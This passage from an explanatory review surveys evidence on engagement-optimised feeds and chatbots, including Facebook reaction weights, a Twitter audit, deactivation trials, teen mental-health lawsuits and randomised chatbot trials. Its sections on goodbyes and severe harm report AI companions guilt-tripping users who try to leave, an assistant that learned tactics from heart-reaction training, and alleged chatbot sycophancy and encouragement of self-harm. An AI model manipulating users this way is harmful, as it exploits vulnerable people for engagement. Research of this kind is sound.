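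About four years after introducing the reactions, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each. Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'* attributes this to evidence that users disliked seeing posts that made people angry. In the example, the change would have made little difference. If eight in ten of the reactions to the furious post are angry and the rest sad, while the photos get only love, the furious post still ranks higher, by 1.29 to 0.58, because of the comments.

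The documents do not show how much the 2018 weights changed what people saw. Posts that draw angry reactions may contain more misinformation under any ranking, so the 2019 finding shows that the weights favoured some bad posts, but not how many more of those posts reached users.

### When longer sessions mean less benefit

A company that cared only about its users might still mistake engagement for happiness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a platform that wants to make people happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who sees guests emptying a bowl of potato chips and refills it. Some guests may love the chips, but others may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

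In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. A session on the platform has two phases:

1. The reflective side is interested. Each item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average and costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, she is still interested with probability $q$.
2. She has had enough and would like to leave. But each item has a probability $p$ of hooking her impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next one without deciding to, and loses $W$.

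Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the "moreishness" of the content. The average benefit $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective side stays away and both are zero. Moreishness therefore lengthens a session while reducing what the user gets from it. The results below use illustrative values of $\bar v = 2$, $W = 1$ and $q = 0.9$.

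| Moreishness $p$ | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

Sessions grow to about 20 items as $p$ approaches 0.91, where the visit has no value to the user. If $p$ rises slightly further, she quits. A company that tracked only session length would have seen steady improvement until its keenest users deleted their accounts.

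The platform could also have reached 20 items by publishing better material. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises to 0.95, the average session is again 20 items long, but the benefit is 20. The two cases could not be told apart from session lengths alone.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because absorbing posts are often better posts. Suppose the value of each item rises with moreishness, so that $\bar v = 2 + 0.4p$. The benefit then rises from 10 to 11 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and engagement is a good guide to benefit over that range. Beyond it, sessions keep getting longer while the benefit falls, reaching zero at about 24 items. The benefit rises and then falls as in the earlier illustration of approval and wellbeing, but here the cause is a conflict within the user.

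The model favours platforms by assuming that users correctly estimate what a visit will be worth, so that on average nobody ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. Someone who always wrongly expects to stay for five minutes could keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off. The model also leaves out any effect of past use on later cravings, such as the preference amplification described earlier. It treats the reflective side's wishes as the user's real ones, which is inconsistent with some theories of wellbeing.

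### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted

Researchers can test whether a real feed serves users' impulses or their considered wishes by asking people about the posts it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

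Researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. For each tweet, they reported what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The comparison feed came from accounts people had chosen to follow, so a preference for angry accounts could not by itself explain a difference between the feeds.

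The table shows the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Outcome | Effect (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
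| Reader's opinion of those opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets, the effect on expressed anger was 0.75. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, since a platform wants them to return, but readers felt more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety, the four emotions measured.

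Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they said they wanted the political tweets the algorithm chose less than the newest ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so longer visits didn't mean that users were getting the political tweets they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed by keeping the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see out of roughly twenty. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than Twitter's, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People who ask for a more pleasant feed may therefore get one that rarely contradicts them, much as a user who rewards a chatbot for agreeing gets a sycophantic one. When the researchers instead broke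 ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably without this side effect.

The third feed was chosen from only twenty tweets, so it may not show what a platform could do with thousands. Participants might have liked civil tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is an imperfect baseline because the ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write. If authors have learned to write angrier tweets because those get more engagement, both feeds contain them and the comparison understates the ranking's effect.

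The problem with Twitter's ranking seems to have persisted after the platform changed owners and became X. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values expressed in posts on X with those that 715 American users said they held. They also found a mismatch, which they trace to tensions in engagement itself.

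### Leaving a platform and changing its ranking

To measure effects that last longer than anger at a tweet, researchers have paid people to leave social media. In 2018 a team led by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow recruited 2,743 American Facebook users and had a randomly chosen group deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the midterm elections. Space Daily's *When economists paid about 2,800 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts* (2026) reports that those who left were more satisfied with their lives, spent more time with their families and were less politically polarised. The team's 2020 paper put the gain in overall wellbeing at about 0.09 standard deviations. Most of the participants went back to Facebook afterwards.

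*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the test before the 2020 election, with Instagram as well as Facebook. It compared people who stayed away for six weeks with people who stayed away for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Exploratory analysis suggested that people over 35 accounted for the Facebook effect and women under 25 for the Instagram effect, but subgroup results like these often fail to replicate.

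The improvement of 0.06 standard deviations (SD) found in the study is small for the average person. It would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to about the 52nd percentile. The average could hide larger effects, since it would be the same if 6 per cent of users improved by a full SD and nobody else changed. A small benefit across hundreds of millions of people can also matter for public health, even if few of them would notice it.

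These experiments measure the effect of using a platform at all. Someone who deactivates Facebook stops seeing its ranked feed, but also loses news from friends, event invitations and political arguments, and gains free time. The improvement might come entirely from the extra time with family, in which case a better ranking would not produce it if people stayed online just as long. The period before an election is probably also an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook.

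Other experiments changed only the feed. In work published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the engagement ranking with a chronological feed for some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 campaign. According to Milli and colleagues, the ranking had no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months later. In a companion experiment, reshared posts increased the amount of political news people saw but did not detectably change their beliefs.

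This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, in which ranked tweets gave people a worse opinion of their opponents. But participants in the audit answered immediately after reading each tweet, and the feeling may fade within hours. Neither set of experiments can show what would happen if a platform changed the ranking for everybody, because when one user switches to a chronological feed, everyone else keeps the old one, and politicians and publishers go on writing whatever the ranking rewards.

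The evidence therefore doesn't show whether engagement ranking makes users' lives worse over months, which is the most important question. The audit measured passing emotions, and the 2023 experiments measured political attitudes. The deactivation studies did measure wellbeing and found a small harm, but they can't show that ranking caused it.

### The dispute over adolescents

People disagree most strongly about the effects on teenagers and young adults, and those who are worried point to the heaviest users. *Reducing Social Media Use May Help Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a study in which students who used social media several times a day were at higher risk of sadness and hopelessness. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) reports that young adults who used social media heavily and already had symptoms such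 as anxiety or depression improved more if they cut down.

Both of these are associations. Unhappy teenagers may go online more, and people who start to feel better may use their phones less. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson (2026), in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health*, argues that time on social media barely predicts young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) makes a similar case from two large studies. Scientific American notes evidence that moderate users score higher on wellbeing than young people who use no social media, which would be surprising if harm simply increased with time spent.

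Trials that restrict social media use have produced conflicting results. The British government ran a month-long study of 13- to 17-year-olds before it announced a ban for teenagers. Participants had a limit of 15 minutes a day on each platform, a block from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or no social media apps at all. Their wellbeing, sleep, concentration and family life improved, according to 星島日報 (Sing Tao Daily, 2026). *Cutting social media for one week dropped depressive symptoms 24.8 percent* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that, in a study of 373 young adults, depressive symptoms fell by that amount after one week of reduced use. But participants in such studies know that they are cutting down and may expect to feel better. Some of the fall over a single week could also come from people who started during a bad week and might have improved anyway.

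In the newest experiments, by contrast, telling young adults to limit themselves to 30 or 60 minutes a day did not improve their mental health (Dolan, 2026, *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*; four experiments, more than 870 participants). The vast majority went over their limits, so the experiments mainly tested the effect of being given a limit, not of keeping to it. For example, if keeping to the limit improved someone's mood by 0.2 SD and one person in five managed it, the average gain would be only 0.04 SD.

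The studies that asked people to cut down on social media were also too small to rule out the modest effects found in the deactivation studies. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 8,700 people in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 SD. The null result is good evidence against large average benefits from asking people to cut down, but weak evidence about what happens to those who do.

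Much of the dispute comes from treating "social media use" as one thing. A girl who messages her friends for an hour after school and one who watches videos about dieting until 2 a.m. may both count as users, but an average of the two describes neither. Sceptics are probably right that total screen time is a poor predictor of distress. The practices that worry parents most, such as use at night, could still be harmful, and a study of hours alone can't isolate their effects. *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) reports research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access.

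### Court cases over design

American courts have taken up the question while researchers still disagree about it. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. According to Scientific American, the case concerned features such as infinite scroll and autoplay, and a failure to warn users of the risks. In the terms of Kleinberg and colleagues, these features raise $p$, because the next item arrives before the user has decided to continue. A judge denied the companies a new trial in June (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*), and Meta appealed in July.

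A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, and in August a judge added $567 million for treatment and other measures against harm to young people. The New Mexico Department of Justice says this was the first judgment to reject Meta's defence under Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection in the autumn, after Meta and then Snap settled with the two teenage plaintiffs, who had blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for compulsive habits that began in childhood. Thousands of lawsuits are pending, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), and the companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people.

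These outcomes do little to settle the scientific dispute. A jury decides whether a company wronged a particular person, and its verdict can be right for that person even if the average effect on teenagers is close to zero. Companies also settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Ferguson goes further and argues that the jury decisions lack a sound scientific basis and may be a way around the constitutional protection of speech.

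In the largest settlement, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to 48 states and several territories, subject to court approval. The average annual payment would be less than 1 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Under the terms published in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. Meta would also have to hide like counts from them and offer them a feed that isn't personalised.

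Critics object that most of Meta's settlement with the states restricts how long teenagers use the apps and doesn't change how feeds are ranked. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, compared the time limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day, as Ortutay, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states*. Kopp (2026), in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine*, argues that Meta earns its money by holding young people's attention, so removing a few features won't change what the company designs for.

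The non-personalised feed is the only term that directly changes the ranking, and it could help fill the gap in the evidence. Teenagers who choose it will differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups would reveal little about the feed's effects. If Meta instead made it the default for a random half of new teenage users and asked both halves about their sleep, mood and friendships a year later, researchers could measure how the ranking affects them.

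## What chatbot use does to wellbeing

Researchers have begun to run randomised trials of how chatbots affect their users. Most lasted a month or less, and no trial involved training a chatbot to increase engagement and then measuring its users' wellbeing. Chai and Meta tuned chatbots on user reactions but published nothing about wellbeing. The researchers who measured wellbeing studied ordinary chatbots or changed a chatbot's manner by other means.

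### Warm and cold versions of one chatbot

The largest trials come from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, took Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model and varied how hard it tried to form a relationship with the user. They used a steering vector, which is a fixed pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activity $h$ while it writes:

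$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $v$ is a pattern that produces relationship-seeking behaviour, such as humour, displays of emotion and claims of lived experience. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how warm or cold the model is, from +1 for the warmest version to −1 for the coldest, with 0 leaving its usual behaviour unchanged. Users can sometimes get a chatbot to abandon written instructions, but it is much harder to override a steering vector through conversation.

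The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five chatbot versions and asked them to talk to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also assigned each person to discuss either emotional and personal topics or British politics, and let some of the chatbots remember earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

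The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones, in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Emotional health combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health combines loneliness and social connection.

| Outcome | Effect of a warm version |
|---|---|
| How engaging the conversations were | +7.4 points |
| How likeable the chatbot was | +5.4 points |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
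| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after a month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after a month | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People who talked to a more likeable chatbot for a month ended up no better or worse off than people who talked to a cold one. This null result is fairly precise, as the 95 per cent confidence interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. That excludes even the small gain of 0.06 SD that people got from leaving Facebook for six weeks. The warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points straight after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

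After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points because they had tired a little of the warmth and grown to like the colder versions more. Meanwhile, their sadness at the end of conversations increased, slightly faster with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", the distinction that Robinson and Berridge drew for drugs.

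The rise in sadness may not reflect a drug-like craving. Most of it came in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and people can be sorry that a pleasant routine is ending without craving it. Participants could also spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44 per cent did, but on average the warm versions got no more goodbyes than the cold ones.

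Based on individual trends, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Pure noise would produce a similar figure, since roughly a quarter of people would fall into each of the four combinations of wanting it more or less and liking it more or less. The difference between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 given both a warm version and emotional topics instead of neither. These results show that these people's attachment and enjoyment were moving in different directions, but they don't show that the people were worse off.

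The choice of topic had a small effect on emotional health. People who talked about their feelings for a month scored 0.06 SD lower than those who talked about politics. Compared with people who had only one conversation, the politics group did better and the feelings group did about the same. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may take up time people could have used better, rather than harm them directly. The comparison with the one-conversation group is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

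For a company that trains on approval, the falling ratings matter most. Raters usually judge a reply or a single conversation, when warmth has its greatest advantage, so their preferences overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot after a month. But ratings peaked at a moderate dose, $\lambda = 0.5$, so a company that optimised them would stop well short of the most extreme behaviour. In the earlier illustration, by contrast, approval kept rising with intensity. Attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship also peaked at $\lambda = 0.5$, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.3.

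The trial's 21 sessions of 5 to 10 minutes add up to only 1.75 to 3.5 hours over the month. Allan Brooks could easily have spent that long with ChatGPT in a day. The trial therefore provides a lot of evidence about short daily chats but very little about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

### Chatbots compared with games, journals and strangers

A trial that compares warm and cold chatbots can't show whether either is better than no chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships at the end. Only 155 people finished, and a trial of that size would usually miss a difference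 smaller than about 0.45 SD, so the result rules out large effects but not modest ones in either direction.

People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say that it had improved their relationships with family and friends. The correlation was 0.71 by the last day. But they did no better on a separate social health scale. Perhaps that scale wasn't sensitive enough to detect a real improvement, or perhaps people who felt close to the chatbot credited it with benefits it hadn't produced. A company that only asked its users whether the product helped would have got a favourable answer in either case.

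According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after the trial. This is some evidence that companion chatbots are not addictive for everyone. It also shows that return visits are a poor measure of harm, since few people would worry about someone who does a crossword every morning.

In a newer trial that added a human alternative, Ruo-Ning Li and her colleagues assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student, another chatted with "Sam", a supportive chatbot the researchers had built, and the third wrote one sentence in a journal. Li reports in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* that the team registered its plans in advance. Loneliness fell by about 9 per cent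 among students who texted another student and by about 2 per cent in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students felt less negative after talking to it than after writing in the journal. The researchers suspect that Sam eased loneliness less than the human partners did because nobody can look after a chatbot in return. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) also reports that after the study, students with a human partner were the most likely to keep going, and those with the journal the least. In this trial, the most helpful activity was therefore the one students were most likely to continue, which gives some support for trusting people's own choices, at least when they have tried the activity for two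 weeks first.

First-year students are also surrounded by potential friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, thinks chatbots might do more for isolated people, such as some of the elderly, who may have no one to talk to instead.

These results seem to contradict *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, in which De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than watching YouTube. Over a week, people felt less lonely after each use, and they underestimated how much better the chatbot had made them feel. The results probably differ mainly because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness right after a conversation, while Li's team gave students a standard questionnaire after two weeks. If a chat relieves someone's loneliness for one of their sixteen waking hours, their answers about life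 in general could easily stay the same.

Talking to a chatbot at night can give a lonely person an easier hour before bed. That benefit is worth having, but the trials give no reason to expect that the person will be less lonely a month later.

#### A chatbot built for therapy

The clearest lasting benefit comes from a chatbot designed to treat people. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave about half the participants access for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of all three conditions fell more in the Therabot group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.9 SD, and the difference remained at eight weeks. Participants trusted Therabot about as much as they would a human professional,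 according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

These effects are large, several times the size of those in the Facebook studies. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list probably explains some of the gap. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing and may put off looking for other help, while those given a new treatment expect to improve. The trial also didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist or with ChatGPT, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from Therabot's special design.

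The researchers warn against applying the result to companion apps. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes their statement that companion chatbots "can be highly engaging" but have not been trained or evaluated to treat clinical symptoms. The trial does show that long, emotional conversations with an AI system can go well for people who are unwell, when the designers aim at recovery and measure it.

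### People who choose to use chatbots more

The best-known trial, and the one most often misread, is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The engaging voice came from written instructions to the model, not from training it to hold people's attention.

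The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life. The first version of the paper reported that voice users ended up less lonely and less dependent than text users, at least at ordinary levels of use. The revised version reports that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect.

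The first analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which is a problem because the assigned mode affected usage time. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.16. Voice and text users who spent the same amount of time may differ in other ways, such as a talkative text user and a quiet voice user, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

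The link between heavy use and worse outcomes remained after the revision. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier at the end of the month, more dependent on it and more likely to report problematic use, and they socialised less. The link was strongest for dependence, with a coefficient of 0.10, compared with 0.03 for loneliness. Loneliness at the start of the month predicted loneliness at the end far better than daily use did, with a coefficient of 0.88.

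The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. They set a minimum of five minutes, and participants chose whether to continue, some for nearly half an hour a day. So heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used the chatbot more because they had more to talk about and fewer people to talk to. Adjusting for loneliness at the start helps only a little, because it doesn't account for what happens during the study. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, he may well be lonelier by the fourth and also spend more evenings with ChatGPT because of the breakup.

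The random assignment offers a weak test of cause. People assigned the engaging voice talked for about 40 per cent longer than those assigned text, so if time with the chatbot were harmful in itself, they should have done worse. In the revised analysis, they didn't. But the conversations were short, so the extra time was less than two minutes a day, and the voice could have had benefits that cancelled out any harm.

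Participants' average loneliness fell slightly during the month. Fang and colleagues point out that, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, the drop could equally be due to the season.

OpenAI also looked at real use. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated checks for emotional content on more than 3 million conversations and received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from people who were among the heaviest users of the voice mode. Most conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of people accounted for a large share of the emotional ones. Even among the heaviest users, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most devoted users, because it appeared on the website while the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

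The two projects together show that usage data can mislead about a chatbot's effects when people choose how to use it. On the live service, most signs of emotion were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, where researchers assigned people to voice or text, text conversations were more emotional. The likely explanation is that people who wanted an emotional conversation on the live service chose voice, and that voice itself did little to cause one.

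### Companion users over time

Studies that follow people for longer can at least show which change came first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people increased their social use of chatbots, they tended to report more emotional isolation at a later survey, and isolation also predicted more chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about equal.

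That would fit a loop that escalates over months, in which loneliness leads people to chatbots and chatbot use then isolates them further. The first step is better supported, while the evidence for the second is weak. Chatbot use predicted later isolation on a measure with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling disconnected. The researchers call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Folk avoids the word "spiral" because a change in someone's life could cause both the isolation and the chatbot use.

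*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, at two points in time. It reports that sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. Two surveys can't establish that the companionship caused either change, because people who were withdrawing from friends for some other reason would show the same pattern.

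The most detailed picture of companion users comes from *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), a survey of 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained more than 460,000 messages. Only 11.8 per cent said they used the app mainly for companionship, but 51 per cent used words like "friend" or "partner" to describe their favourite character. Evidently, some people form these relationships while using the app for something else, or are reluctant to say that companionship is their main reason for using it.

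Across the whole sample, more intense use was associated with higher wellbeing. Intensity covered time spent, the number of characters a person talked to, how attached they felt and how much the app had become part of their day. But people who came mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than the rest, by about as much as single people did compared with those in a relationship.

Zhang and colleagues also report that this gap was wider among people who used the app more intensely and among those who disclosed more about themselves. These two findings are rather different when their coefficients are added up. The table gives the change in wellbeing associated with more intense use and with more disclosure.

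| | People with other main purposes | People mainly seeking companionship |
|---|---|---|
| More intense use | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| More self-disclosure | +0.08 | −0.30 |

Among people seeking companionship, heavy users were no worse off than light users. The wellbeing gap between companionship seekers and other users widened with heavier use because heavy users with other purposes were doing better than light ones. But companionship seekers who confided more did report lower wellbeing.

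That second result depends on the roughly 130 people who named companionship as their main purpose. When the researchers instead identified companionship from people's own descriptions, its interaction with disclosure was no longer significant. Distress is also an obvious reason to confide. Of the chats with the most disclosure, 61 per cent dealt with emotional distress and 18 per cent with suicidal thoughts. People with such troubles would have low wellbeing whether or not they told a chatbot about them.

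Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* quotes Diyi Yang, who leads the laboratory behind the study, as saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". Her study can't show this, because the researchers questioned each person only once, and loneliness was one of the six items in their wellbeing score. The study better supports the more modest claim that people with few close friends were more likely to seek companionship from the app, with no sign that this made up for the missing friends.

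Average effects may be the wrong thing to look for. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and sorted them into types, because the link between use and loneliness differed so much between kinds of people. The same app could give one user practice at conversation and another a reason to stay home, and a study that averaged the two would miss both effects.

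### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Some companion apps hold on to users in ways the users don't enjoy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 replies that six popular companion apps gave when a user said goodbye. About four in ten replies used emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving, hinting at something interesting the user would miss, or ignoring the goodbye. One of the six apps never did this, so companion apps can be built without it.

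In experiments, 3,300 American adults chatted with an AI companion and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply when they said goodbye. The manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though from a low base, because a goodbye normally ends a conversation. More importantly, people stayed because of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment. Some kept typing to object to being held back.

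This is a direct example of engagement rising without enthusiasm. The tactic may backfire in the long run, because people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to stop using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of social media similarly predicts that sessions get longer until the user quits.

The study measured neither wellbeing nor the effects of training. It can't show whether these apps plead because a reward favoured longer chats, because somebody wrote a clingy character, or because the model was imitating the way lovers talk in fiction. Meta trained its assistant on heart reactions, and the assistant learned to say goodbye too early. Training on the number of messages would instead reward a chatbot for delaying goodbyes.

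### Severe harm

The trials can't reliably measure the worst outcomes, because these are too rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. If Kirk and colleagues' 2,028 participants were typical users, one or two of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, far too few to compare the warm and cold versions.

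ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so the same percentages come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. These figures count people whose messages contained such signs, but don't show whether ChatGPT contributed. Many people are suicidal or psychotic at any given time, and some of them will mention it to a chatbot.

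The estimates also depend heavily on how accurate the detection is, as OpenAI acknowledged. If the system flagged 7 users in every 10,000, an error rate of just 5 in 10,000 would make most of those flags false alarms. The system could also miss people, particularly those whose delusions sound like ordinary enthusiasm for a business or a theory. The estimates are good enough to conclude that a company of this size has to plan for such conversations every day, but not to tell whether the rate is higher than it would be without chatbots.

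Individual cases can show in detail what a chatbot told someone who came to harm, as the Brooks transcripts do, but not how often this happens or what would have happened otherwise. The American consumer group Public Citizen argues in *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) that the bonds people form with AI companions raise the risk of mental health crises and suicide so much that the products are defective. The cases can be read that way, but supporting the claim would require data on rates.

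Several families have made similar claims in court. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that the app had drawn him into an intense, sexualised relationship with a character and failed to respond properly when he spoke of suicide. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

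Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from telling his family how he felt and helped him plan his suicide. They later added a claim that OpenAI had relaxed its rules on discussing self-harm to increase engagement. OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply that November, saying that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The plaintiffs in seven more lawsuits filed that month, including Brooks, accused the company of releasing GPT-4o too early despite warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative.

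Of all this evidence, the engagement claim in the Raine case comes closest to linking what a company rewards to what happens to a user. To prove it, a plaintiff will need internal documents on how OpenAI weighed return visits against safety. Unlike outside researchers, a court can order the company to hand those over.

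## What could be optimised instead, and what each option costs

A company could change what it rewards without a court order, by relying less on user reactions, asking for judgments later or measuring something closer to wellbeing. Legislators could also set limits. Each option has a drawback, usually a loss of speed, precision or some users' goodwill.

### Using reactions without chasing them

The simplest change is to monitor user reactions without training on them. The chatbot then can't learn tactics like the early goodbyes that earned Meta's assistant heart reactions. A company can still refuse to release a version that users like less than the current one, as Han and colleagues suggested doing using predicted heart scores.

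Setting a minimum for approval selects for it much less strongly than maximising it does. Suppose a company builds ten versions whose approval scores follow a bell curve. If it releases the most popular one, that version will average about 1.5 standard deviations (SD) above the mean. If it only rejects versions below the mean and chooses among the rest for reasons unrelated to approval, the released version will average about 0.8 SD above the mean.

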